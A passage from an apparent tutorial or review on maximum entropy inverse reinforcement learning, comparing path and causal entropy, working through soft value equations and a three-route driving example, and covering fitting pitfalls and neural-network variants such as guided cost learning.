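Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later called the path formula's original justification heuristic and gave a proper one. Among all distributions over trajectories with the right feature expectations, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$, the product of the transition probabilities. This divergence, $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$, measures how far $p$ departs from $q$. If we consider only distributions that some policy can produce, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving minus the causal entropy. The path formula and maximum causal entropy therefore minimise the same quantity, but the path formula goes wrong because it can also change the transition probabilities.

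Snoswell and colleagues still think the original model has unrealised value. They read its distribution as a policy that can vary over time, which is more expressive than a fixed one. That reading works only where a policy can produce the distribution, and in the shortcut world none can. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already called their 2008 treatment of chance outcomes approximate. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still uses this treatment for stochastic environments, giving a trajectory distribution that depends on the dynamics.

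### Choosing without seeing the future

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with causal entropy. With the dynamics given, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mu_E,$$

where $S_{1:t}$ are the states up to time $t$ and $A_{1:t-1}$ the earlier actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe it more generally as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL the unknown process is the policy and the known one is the world.

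The conditioning stops at time $t$ because the agent doesn't know the future when it acts. Standard conditional entropy uses the whole sequence of states, including those that come after the action. In the shortcut world, the next state always reveals which option the agent took, so conditional entropy is zero for every policy, even a random one. Conditioning on later states would also imply that the agent took the shortcut because it knew how the coin would land.

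To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $w$ to the feature constraint, as before. For fixed $w$, the task is to maximise expected reward plus causal entropy, and we can work backwards from the end. At the last step, let $Q(a)$ be the reward of action $a$. The best probabilities maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big(Q(a) - \ln \pi(a)\big)$$

while summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes $Q(a)-\ln\pi(a)$ the same number for every action. Call it $V$. Then $\pi(a) = e^{Q(a)-V}$, and since the probabilities sum to one, $V = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. This $V$ is also the largest total of reward and entropy that the agent can obtain from that state.

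One step earlier the agent faces the same problem, except that each action now brings its immediate reward plus the average $V$ of the state it leads to. Repeating the argument gives the soft value equations, here with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$Q_t(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

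The last expression is the soft-optimal policy. Ordinary planning uses the same equations with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. In a small world, one backward sweep through the time steps solves the equations.

As Ziebart and colleagues point out, the path formula replaces the average $\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ with $\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)e^{V(s')}$. For the shortcut, the replacement is $\ln(0.5e^{1}+0.5e^{-100}) = 0.307$, while the true average is −49.5. The replacement is never smaller than the average, so the path formula overvalues any action whose possible next states differ in value. When those differences are small, the excess is roughly half the variance of $V$. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds only about 0.005 units of reward, but a standard deviation of 2 adds around 2 units, enough to multiply the odds of an action by seven.

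Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a pursuit game in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 1. In each of six settings, they trained the models on five simulated trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal-entropy model predicted consistently better. The test is small and artificial, but the simulated agents followed a mixture of optimal policies with different planning horizons, so their behaviour did not match the soft-optimal formula exactly.

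### Where the two versions agree

In a deterministic world every feasible transition has probability one, so transition entropy is zero. The policies agree too. Without discounting, $Q_t(s_t,a_t)$ is simply the immediate reward plus $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory then cancels every intermediate value:

$$\prod_t e^{Q_t(s_t,a_t)-V_t(s_t)} = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{V_0(s_0)}}.$$

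This is the path formula from the last section, with $Z = e^{V_0(s_0)}$. For the driver with three routes, the soft value at home is −2.02, which equals the highest possible total of reward and entropy calculated in that section.

The agreement requires a fixed starting state. If trips start in different places and the model normalises over all of them at once, the path formula also shifts probability towards favourable starting points, so each trip needs its own $Z$. With discounting, Gleave and Toyer keep the equality only by raising the probability of the action at time $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, and the results no longer form a probability distribution.

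### Other entropies and other baselines

Maximising entropy keeps a model close to uniform randomness, and choosing a different baseline changes the model's default behaviour. Relative-entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures divergence from a baseline policy combined with the dynamics. Each trajectory's probability is then also proportional to the baseline policy's probability of taking those actions. The reward only has to account for departures from the baseline, so if the baseline driver already prefers the motorway, the reward doesn't need to include that preference. An action that the baseline never takes has zero probability, whatever its reward. Snoswell and colleagues show that this method differs from the path formula only in its reference distribution, so it overweights lucky outcomes in the same way.

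The baseline also matters for overlapping routes. In the last section's example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, the path formula gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues counted this as a merit, but Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as a defect. If the two overlapping routes differ only in a trivial final stretch, a traveller effectively has two options, and the probabilities should approach one half for the separate route and one quarter for each overlapping route. A baseline that picks evenly at each junction would produce this split.

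Mai and colleagues give the entropy of each state's choice its own weight, which they learn from the data. As the weight at the second junction falls towards zero, the split moves from a third each to a half and two quarters. Their model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard one on taxi data and in a grid world. However, the added flexibility makes the reward harder to interpret, because halving the entropy weight at any one junction has the same effect on the choice there as doubling every difference in value.

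Tsallis entropy goes further, and allows actions to have zero probability. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replace $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ with $\tfrac12(1-\pi(a\mid s))$. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \max\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha - \tau(s),\,0\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature and $\tau(s)$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. (The $Q$ here comes from a matching version of the soft value equations.) Probability now falls in a straight line as value falls, and reaches zero. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a whole family of such entropies, with an index that runs continuously from dense policies to sparse ones.

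Suppose the driver with routes of 3, 4 and 5 minutes averages 3.25 minutes. Maximising the usual entropy gives the routes probabilities of 79, 17 and 4 per cent, while maximising Tsallis entropy gives 75, 25 and 0. The difference grows with the number of actions. If one action is worth 5 units more than each of a thousand others, the usual soft-optimal policy takes it 13 per cent of the time, because the thousand small probabilities add up. With $\alpha = 1$, the Tsallis policy always takes it.

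When routes can have zero probability, fitting a driver who always takes the fastest one no longer requires an infinite weight, since −1 per minute is enough. But −2 and −50 fit equally well, so some of the old ambiguity returns. A single trip on a route with zero probability also makes the log loss infinite. Lee and colleagues instead prove a worst-case guarantee for the Brier score, which stays finite because it squares the errors in the predicted probabilities. In their simulations, the method achieved higher average returns than existing imitation methods.

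When behaviour has no natural end, its total entropy is usually infinite. Discounting makes it finite, but gives later choices less weight. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* instead uses the long-run average of causal entropy per step, so that choices count equally whenever they occur. Using this average requires every policy to settle into stable long-run frequencies, and it determines soft values only up to a constant. The usual proof that repeated updates converge relies on the discount factor, so the paper modifies the transition probabilities to restore convergence.

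The same paper treats mean-field games, in which each member of a large population responds to the distribution of everyone's states. Its method requires the fitted policy to reproduce the state distribution in the data. Maximising entropy can therefore only spread the actions within each state, not draw the policy towards states that the population rarely visits. In two simulated examples, on malware and consumer choice, the fitted policies came close to the demonstrators'.

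### Making the choice, and spotting a wrong one

When each action has only one possible result, the path formula is the better choice because it is simpler and gives the same answer as causal entropy. When chance matters, causal entropy is the right choice, and the path formula is a tolerable approximation only if the possible outcomes of each action differ little in soft value. Users can also make this choice unknowingly through the software they pick. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, a popular neural-network method, builds on the path formula and is well founded only for deterministic worlds. Tsallis entropy is worth considering when there are many actions that the demonstrator would never take, and a baseline policy when there is a known habit to measure against.

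Maximising the wrong entropy has detectable effects. Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut on 20 per cent of trips and so ends up in the bad state on 10 per cent of all trips. The only feature is whether a trip ends in that state. The three models below all match the 10 per cent figure in training.

| Model | Weight on bad state | Shortcut taken | Bad outcomes when the policy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
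| Path formula | −1.10 | 40% | 20% |
| Path entropy with a fair coin | −4.16 | 20% | 10% |
| Causal entropy | −2.77 | 20% | 10% |

The path formula matches the data by assuming that gamblers win three times out of four. With a fair coin, its policy produces bad outcomes twice as often as in the demonstrations. To detect this error, one can run the fitted policy in a simulator with the real dynamics and compare its feature averages with the demonstrator's. If they disagree even though the fit has converged, the model has probably treated chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

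When the coin is fair, maximising path entropy passes this check but still gets the reward wrong. The bonus for randomness makes the shortcut more attractive, so the fit needs a heavier penalty on the bad state to keep use of the shortcut down to 20 per cent. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, that penalty overstates their dislike of the bad state by half, and running the policy in the world where it was fitted won't reveal the error.

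## Fitting the model step by step in a small world

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make its average features equal the observed ones. A short loop can do this if a computer can list every state. The loop below maximises causal entropy, so it works with or without chance outcomes.

### The loop

The user first chooses features that add up along a trip, and a horizon $T$, the largest number of decisions in any trip. The demonstrations enter only through the observed averages,

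$$\mu_E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\phi(s^i_t,a^i_t),$$

where $i$ numbers the trips and $\gamma = 1$ means no discounting. Starting from any weights, usually zero, the loop repeats these steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Work back from the last decision with the soft value equations, which give the soft values $V_t(s)$ and the policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)$.
2. **Forward pass.** Let $D_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. Begin with the known starting probabilities and push them forward: $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$.
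3. **Expected averages.** Compute $\mathbb{E}_w[\phi] = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$.
4. **Gradient step.** Replace $w$ by $w + \alpha\,(\mu_E - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi])$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
5. **Stopping test.** Stop when every gap between observed and expected averages is small compared with the standard error of the observed one.

Gleave and Toyer call this dual ascent because each round solves for the best policy exactly but moves the weights by only one step.

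The two passes make the calculation practical. A road network with 20 successive choices between two segments has over a million routes but only 40 segments, and the work in each pass grows with the number of segments. Trips with different destinations need separate passes. Ziebart and colleagues made each destination an absorbing state, which the driver never leaves and where no further costs arise, and fitted one set of weights to all the trips.

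### The three routes as a network

This example uses the driver whose routes last 3, 4 and 5 minutes and who averages 3.5 minutes. Suppose the 3- and 5-minute routes share the first minute and then split at a junction, where the fast road takes two more minutes and the slow road takes four. The 4-minute route is a separate, direct road. The driver makes one decision at home and sometimes a second at the junction, so the horizon is 2.

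With a weight of zero, the soft value is $\ln 2$ at the junction and $\ln 3$ at home. The driver heads for the junction with probability two thirds and chooses evenly there, so each route has probability one third and the average is 4 minutes. The gap is $3.5 - 4 = -0.5$, so with a step size of 1 the weight becomes $-0.5$.

In the second round, the fast road from the junction costs 1 and the slow road 2, so the junction's soft value is $\ln(e^{-1}+e^{-2}) = -0.687$. Getting there takes a minute, which brings the value of heading for it to −1.187, against −2 for the direct road. The probability of heading for the junction is therefore

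$$\frac{e^{-1.187}}{e^{-1.187}+e^{-2}} = 0.693.$$

The forward pass then gives an average of 3.68 minutes, and the next weight is about −0.68.

| Weight | Heads for junction | Takes fast road there | Average minutes | Gap | Log loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 4.000 | −0.500 | 1.099 |
| −0.500 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 3.680 | −0.180 | 0.930 |
| −0.680 | 0.713 | 0.796 | 3.579 | −0.079 | 0.907 |
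| −0.758 | 0.722 | 0.820 | 3.538 | −0.038 | 0.903 |
| −0.834 (limit) | 0.732 | 0.841 | 3.500 | 0 | 0.901 |

At the solution, the fast route has probability $0.732 \times 0.841 = 0.616$, the slow route $0.732 \times 0.159 = 0.116$ and the direct road 0.268. The entropy calculation gave the same route probabilities without any network. A correct program must reproduce all three, so readers can use this example to test their own code.

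Each update roughly halves the remaining error, and the weight first rounds to −0.834 after eleven updates. Newton's method, which divides the gap by the variance of the feature under the model, reaches that value in three updates (−0.75, −0.832, −0.834). With many features, a quasi-Newton routine such as L-BFGS-B works in much the same way, estimating the curvature as it runs.

A step size that is too large prevents convergence. With a step size of 5, the weight jumps to −2.5, back to −0.44, then to −1.52, and never settles.

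### When the problem is convex

For a fixed starting state, the loop minimises

$$g(w) = V_0(s_0) - w\cdot\mu_E,$$

which is the log loss in the table's last column. Gleave and Toyer note that the original problem, maximising entropy over policies, is not convex in general. But $g$ is always convex when the reward is linear. For any fixed policy, the total of entropy and weighted feature gaps is a linear function of $w$, and $g$ is the largest of these linear functions. Every starting point therefore leads to the same minimum of $g$, if it has one, with or without chance. This argument fails for a reward that is not linear in its parameters, such as a neural network.

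When outcomes involve chance, though, $g$ can differ from the log loss of a finite sample, because the outcome frequencies in a few trips rarely match the probabilities in the dynamics exactly.

The shortcut ends in the bad state half the time. Suppose the agent takes it on two trips out of ten and reaches the bad state both times, so the bad state appears on 20 per cent of trips. To match that figure, the model must take the shortcut 40 per cent of the time, which gives the bad state a weight of −0.81. If we instead maximise the likelihood of the agent's actions, the model takes the shortcut 20 per cent of the time and the weight is −2.77. If the agent had avoided the bad state both times, the likelihood fit would be unchanged, but feature matching would push the weight to minus infinity.

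So with few trips and known transition probabilities, the likelihood of the actions is the better objective, even though it may not be convex. As another remedy, Ziebart and colleagues suggest fitting the model to the raw averages, running the fitted policy in the known dynamics to get better estimates of those averages, and then fitting the model again.

### Scaling the features

The choice of time unit can stop the loop from converging, even though −0.834 per minute and −0.0139 per second express the same preference. If we measure time in seconds and keep a step size of 1, the first gap is −30, so the weight jumps from zero to −30 per second. The model then always takes the fastest route, so the gap becomes +30 and the weight returns to zero. The weight keeps alternating between these two values forever.

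Scaling also helps prevent numerical underflow. Double-precision numbers can't hold $e^{-800}$, so a program that multiplies exponentials along a trip of 800 segments, each with a reward of $-1$, gets zero and then tries to take its logarithm. Storing soft values and subtracting the largest value before each log-sum-exp prevents this. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by $1-\gamma$, so that its discounted total also lies between 0 and 1, however long the trip.

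### Regularising when trips are few

Fitting the average of a few trips exactly fits its sampling error too. For features with a range of $B$, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to $k$ features at once) guarantees that all $k$ averages are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability $1-\delta$, once there are

$$n \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trips. For travel times between 3 and 5 minutes, an error of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 738 trips. For 22 features with the same range it is 1,356, so adding features is cheap. Ziebart and colleagues point to this logarithmic growth as an advantage over margin methods, whose bounds grow linearly with the number of features. The bound is also pessimistic. A normal approximation puts the requirement for this driver at about 185 trips.

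With fewer trips than that, it makes sense to allow each average a tolerance or, equivalently, to penalise large weights. The standard error is a natural choice of tolerance. For the ten trips it is 0.21 minutes, and the weight shrinks from −0.834 to −0.45. For a thousand trips in the same proportions it is 0.021 minutes, and the weight is −0.79. If a feature's gap is within its tolerance when its weight is zero and the other weights are fitted, its weight stays at exactly zero, which helps when the model includes features the driver may not care about.

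The tolerance needs units as well. A tolerance of 0.1 seconds is strict, but 0.1 hours is six minutes, which is more than the difference between any two of these routes and so sets the weight to zero. Applying one penalty to all the unscaled features regularises some heavily and others hardly at all.

Audiffren and colleagues cap the weights instead. If the largest weight exceeds a limit after an update, they shrink all the weights in proportion. They interpret the cap as the minimum randomness that the designer wants to keep in the policy. A tolerance seems preferable when the data are a sample of trips, because its size can be set from the standard error, whereas the data provide no basis for choosing a cap.

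Stopping early also regularises the fit, though less visibly. A run that starts from zero and stops once the gap is below 0.1 minutes ends at −0.68, and a run from −2 with the same rule would stop on the other side of the solution. It is cleaner to set an explicit tolerance and run the loop to convergence.

### Discounting and trip length

Discounting is necessary when behaviour never ends, because the totals may otherwise be infinite. For trips that end, it mostly does harm. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per decision, the 23rd road segment counts for about a tenth of the first, so how drivers finish a long trip barely affects the fit. The result also depends on how the mapmaker divided the roads. In the small network, the slow route's five minutes count as $1 + 0.9\times 4 = 4.6$, while the direct road's four minutes count as 4 because that road is a single segment. The policy matches the discounted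 averages but may not match the actual ones.

A constant reward or penalty per step has no effect on the predictions when all trips have the same number of steps, because it adds the same total to each, but it changes them when lengths vary. Adding one unit of reward per segment to the small network makes each two-segment route 2.7 times as likely relative to the direct road. Ziebart and colleagues therefore included such a constant, and estimated that Pittsburgh's taxi drivers treated each extra segment as equivalent to an extra 1.4 seconds.

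Variable episode lengths can also leak information about the reward, according to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any positive reward per step teaches an agent to balance it. In MountainCar, another standard problem, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative reward per step teaches an agent to drive there. A method can therefore succeed at either by learning only the sign of the reward, and some methods favour one sign by construction. The documentation cites a 2021 study by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL, a neural-network imitation method, reached a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations.

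Because of this termination bias, the library's guidance is to compare methods only on episodes of fixed length, and by default several of the methods cannot be trained on episodes of varying length. Exceptions are allowed when the condition for ending an episode is trivial and the task is hard, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over, provided the user discloses the information leak.

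The case for fixed lengths is strong for benchmarks, where success is supposed to show that a method can learn a reward, but weaker for the commuter, whose trips end at work. For these trips, treating arrival as absorbing is reasonable. Under that assumption, however, any negative weight on minutes makes the fastest route the most likely, so predicting that route correctly is weak evidence for the fitted weight. The proportions of the other two routes are a better test.

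### Exact and approximate visit counts

Ziebart and colleagues published pseudocode for a similar pair of passes in 2008 and changed how it handles trip endings in 2010. Snoswell and colleagues prove that both versions can compute the wrong expected visits for the path formula, so a program that follows either may take gradient steps in the wrong direction.

Their exact algorithm replaces the forward simulation of a policy with two sums. The forward sum $\alpha_t(s)$ adds up chance times $e^{\text{reward}}$ over every partial path that reaches state $s$ at time $t$, and the backward sum $\beta_t(s)$ does the same for every way of continuing. The probability of a visit is their product divided by $Z$. For the junction in the small network at the solution, that is

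$$\frac{e^{w}\,(e^{2w}+e^{4w})}{Z} = \frac{0.434 \times 0.224}{0.133} \approx 0.73,$$

the same as before. The two calculations agree here because there is no chance and every route reaches the destination.

The proof uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The old forward pass gives every state the same expected number of visits, whatever the reward. The path formula gives more probability to paths through rewarding states. If there are two states, worth 1 and 0, it puts the agent in the better one 73 per cent of the time. The old visit counts are therefore wrong for the path formula, although they match what a real agent would do in that world. The old algorithm plans with the path formula, which treats random outcomes as if the agent chose them, and then simulates the plan with the true probabilities, so its gradient is correct for neither version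 of the method. The exact algorithm uses the path formula consistently, but it keeps this mistaken treatment of random outcomes.

The exact sums are slow when trips vary in length, because the backward sum must run separately for each possible length. Snoswell and colleagues add an artificial state with zero reward that the agent can enter at any time but never leave. They pad every demonstration with this state to the length of the longest. This leaves the fitted reward unchanged, and running time grows with the longest length instead of its square. In their tests on FrozenLake, a simulated walk over slippery ice, padding made the fit about 10 times faster on a 4-by-4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8-by-8 grid. Padding does not remove termination bias, because it reproduces the variable-length model exactly.

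They also compared the algorithms on the small grid, with 50 demonstrations and 50 repeats. Their error measure is the true value lost by acting optimally for the learned reward, summed over all states. The error averaged 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for the 2010 revision. The log-likelihoods of the demonstrations, in the same order, were −133, −336 and −365. The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't include the causal-entropy version, which is the natural choice for slippery ice.

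In that experiment, the error did not fall to zero with more data, because even optimal walkers reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes. The error did fall to zero when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful episodes. This filtering would not work for the causal-entropy version, because no policy on slippery ice succeeds every time and so no finite weights could match the filtered averages.

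Their test on taxi data from Porto avoids the problem of luck, since a turn leads where the driver intends. The road network had 292,604 segments. They trained the models on 13,551 trips and predicted the routes of 5,808 others. The table gives medians, and "feature distance" measures how far the predicted route's feature totals are from those of the real route.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Feature distance |
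|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 64.3% | 0.84 km |
| Shortest path | 50.5% | 1.00 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

Snoswell and colleagues attribute the old algorithm's poor result to its approximate gradients. The last column suggests that the fit failed completely. No trip in the data was longer than 29 km, but a feature distance of 178 km implies a predicted route of at least 60 km, so the learned weights must have rewarded some driving for its own sake. The approximation isn't always this damaging. In Pittsburgh, the most likely routes under Ziebart and colleagues' model matched 79 per cent of the distance driven, against 72 per cent for a fastest-route rule. They had restricted the model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, mainly to speed up computation, and this also limited driving in circles.

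A new project in a world whose states can all be listed doesn't need to choose between these algorithms if it uses the causal-entropy loop. The loop's policy and visits come from the same model, provided the program keeps a separate policy for each time step when the horizon is finite. Fitting is also practical on a large map, since each of the Porto models took about eight hours on a 24-core machine.

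### When the fit goes wrong

If the driver takes the fastest route every morning, the gap shrinks with each update but never closes, so the weight keeps growing in magnitude. With a step size of 1, the weight is about −4.7 after 100 updates and −6.9 after 1,000, so the reported value depends mostly on when the program stopped. Plotting the weight against the number of updates reveals the problem, whereas the gap alone looks like ordinary convergence.

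Small samples often cause this even when the demonstrator has no extreme preference. Audiffren and colleagues simulated a motorway on which the expert avoided collisions and stayed on the left, although the true reward was the same in every lane. They gave the learner a single demonstration, which supported a strong preference for the left throughout, so the weights grew until they reached the cap. Further updates then brought little benefit, and Audiffren and colleagues warn that such updates can make the plain maximum entropy method overfit. A tolerance or a cap keeps the weights finite, but only demonstrations in other lanes could show that the preference was accidental.

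Suppose the driver at the junction can also circle the block in either direction, which takes a minute and leads back to the junction. Each extra lap doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{w}$. With $w = -0.5$, the product is $2 \times 0.607 = 1.21$, so the total weight of the routes grows with the number of laps. The partition function $Z$ is therefore infinite, even though each extra minute lowers a route's weight. The sum converges only if $w$ is below −0.693.

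Some weights make soft values and expected trip lengths keep rising as the horizon grows. Ziebart and colleagues show that the solution avoids this problem if all demonstrated trips end, but fitting can still pass through weights that cause it, and weights of zero are among them. Starting from strongly negative weights helps if the steps are small enough not to overshoot. Setting a finite horizon or excluding routes with loops removes the problem but changes which routes the model allows.

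**A recording can cut a trip short.** Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used simulation library, distinguishes termination, where the episode ends for a reason inside the task, from truncation, where an outside limit stops it. Treating truncation as termination distorts the fitted reward. If a GPS logger stops after four minutes and the program treats that as arrival, the one slow trip in ten counts as four minutes and the average falls to 3.4. The fitted weight becomes −1.06, which overstates the driver's dislike of extra minutes by about a quarter. Trips that cluster at exactly the same maximum length may have been truncated. The remedy is to score only the recorded decisions, using their likelihood, and not to count the cut-off as an arrival. If the limit is part of the task, as with a parking meter about to expire, the state must include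 the time remaining.

The data cannot determine the weight of a feature that is the same on every route. If every route crosses the same bridge, the observed and expected numbers of crossings are equal whatever the weight, so the weight stays at its starting value. Audiffren and colleagues start from random weights, which here would leave a random preference about bridges. Combinations of features can have the same problem, which is easy to miss. The Porto model splits distance by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and whether there is a toll, giving 14 features in four groups. The features in each group add up to the total distance, so raising every lane weight by one and lowering every road-type weight by one changes no prediction. Three independent combinations of this kind are undetermined. The fitted weight on toll roads is therefore meaningful only relative to the weight on no-toll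 roads.

Refitting from several random starting points exposes these undetermined combinations, because the weights differ between fits while the predictions agree. The combinations also appear as zero eigenvalues, one for each, in the covariance matrix of the features under the fitted model. A penalty on the weights will make the program return one answer, but the penalty, rather than the drivers' behaviour, then determines which one.

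## Fitting the model with neural networks and samples

The fitting loop in the last section sweeps over every state twice per update, which is impossible for many demonstrators because they have too many states. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. The loop also requires the dynamics, which are often unknown.

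The gradient shows which part breaks. For any reward $R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the log-likelihood per trip is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first average depends only on the recordings. The second is taken over everything the model might do under the current reward, so computing it requires solving the planning problem again after every update. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate the second average.

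### A network in place of the weights

The earliest of these methods changed the reward and left the planning alone. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward. If $\mu_D(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ in the data and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the model's, the gradient is

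$$\sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

When the demonstrators visit a state more often than the model does, the update raises that state's reward, and the rewards of states with similar features tend to rise too. The entropy term is still in the log-sum-exp of the backward pass, so the method still needs a list of states and known dynamics.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell is good if it lies near objects of two particular colours, bad if it lies near only the first, and neutral otherwise. A linear reward can't express this rule and did poorly. The network matched a Gaussian process, which predicts a state's reward from those of similar states, but needed more demonstrations. In a harder test, a cell's reward depended on whether exactly four or exactly five of the nine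 cells around it were blue. The network did better on this test than the Gaussian process, which generalised poorly to combinations it had not seen. The network was slightly more prone to overfitting when the features included irrelevant colours.

A non-linear reward can have few parameters. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) defined a reward that falls as the squared distance between a state's features and a learned ideal point grows. They measured this distance in a curved space so that features can interact. They fitted 18 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, and their 15-parameter reward predicted visitors' paths better than a 1,601-parameter network. The test set held only four walks, so the ranking could easily change, but it is unsurprising because 18 walks are too few to fit 1,601 parameters.

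Gleave and Toyer note that with a non-linear reward, the problem loses its original feature-matching justification, although it still seems to work well in practice. Suppose the network's last layer is linear. Once training converges, the model matches the demonstrators' averages of the last hidden layer's outputs, but the network learned to compute those outputs while fitting the same data. Jaynes's argument starts from fixed information, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers rewards built from features that someone picked for a reason. Neither carries over in a useful form, so likelihood is the only justification left for the method.

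A more flexible reward also reduces the effect of maximising entropy. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if the reward has a free number for every state and action, with no penalty on its size, the fitted policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the demonstrator. With a separate reward for each of the three routes, the model would copy the recorded 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and a route that nobody drove in ten trips would get probability zero. Maximising entropy can spread behaviour only as far as the constraints allow, and here they fix it completely. A penalty, a limited architecture or early stopping keeps a large network from this outcome, so those choices largely determine how far the model spreads probability beyond the recorded behaviour.

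### Sampling trajectories and reweighting them

When nobody can list the states, we can estimate the second average from samples. Importance sampling draws trajectories from some other distribution $q$ and corrects for the difference:

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

Each trajectory $\tau$ sampled from $q$ gets the weight $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, and the weighted average of a feature estimates its average under the model. The estimate converges to the correct value as the number of samples grows if $q$ gives some probability to every trajectory possible under the model.

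Suppose the sampler never draws the driver's five-minute route. At the correct weight of −0.834 per minute, the estimated average is then 3.30 minutes instead of 3.5, so the updates move the weight towards zero. They stop only when it reaches zero, where an even split between the three- and four-minute routes gives an average of 3.5. The fitted weight would wrongly imply that the driver doesn't mind long journeys.

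Guided cost learning, from Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, tackles this by training the sampler along with the reward. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move $q$ towards trajectories that the current reward favours. The sampler maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(\tau)] + H(q),$$

so the entropy term now sits in the sampler's objective. Without it, the sampler would settle on the single best trajectory and say nothing about the rest of $Z$. In a toy problem with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that they needed both the entropy term and the importance weights to recover the true distribution.

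They also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. If a demonstrated trajectory is not among the samples, the fit can raise that trajectory's reward without raising the estimate of $Z$, and the apparent likelihood grows without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches.

The method learned two tasks on a real robot from 25 to 30 human demonstrations each. The comparison method was relative-entropy IRL, which doesn't adapt its sampler.

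| Task and reward | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring almonds, no network | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants the reward itself. On the pouring task, the policy learned during training worked far better than a policy trained from scratch on the final reward. Finn and colleagues explain that such rewards tend to fit only near the demonstrations, and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. The method therefore succeeds at imitation but is much less successful at inferring what the demonstrator wants.

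The learned reward also depends on two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in reward along a trajectory, and the other favours rewards under which every demonstration makes steady progress. Both suit a robot putting down a plate, but the second would be wrong for a guard on patrol, who never gets closer to finishing. Even with these penalties, Finn and colleagues couldn't learn a reward directly from camera pixels, because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

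### Training a policy against a classifier

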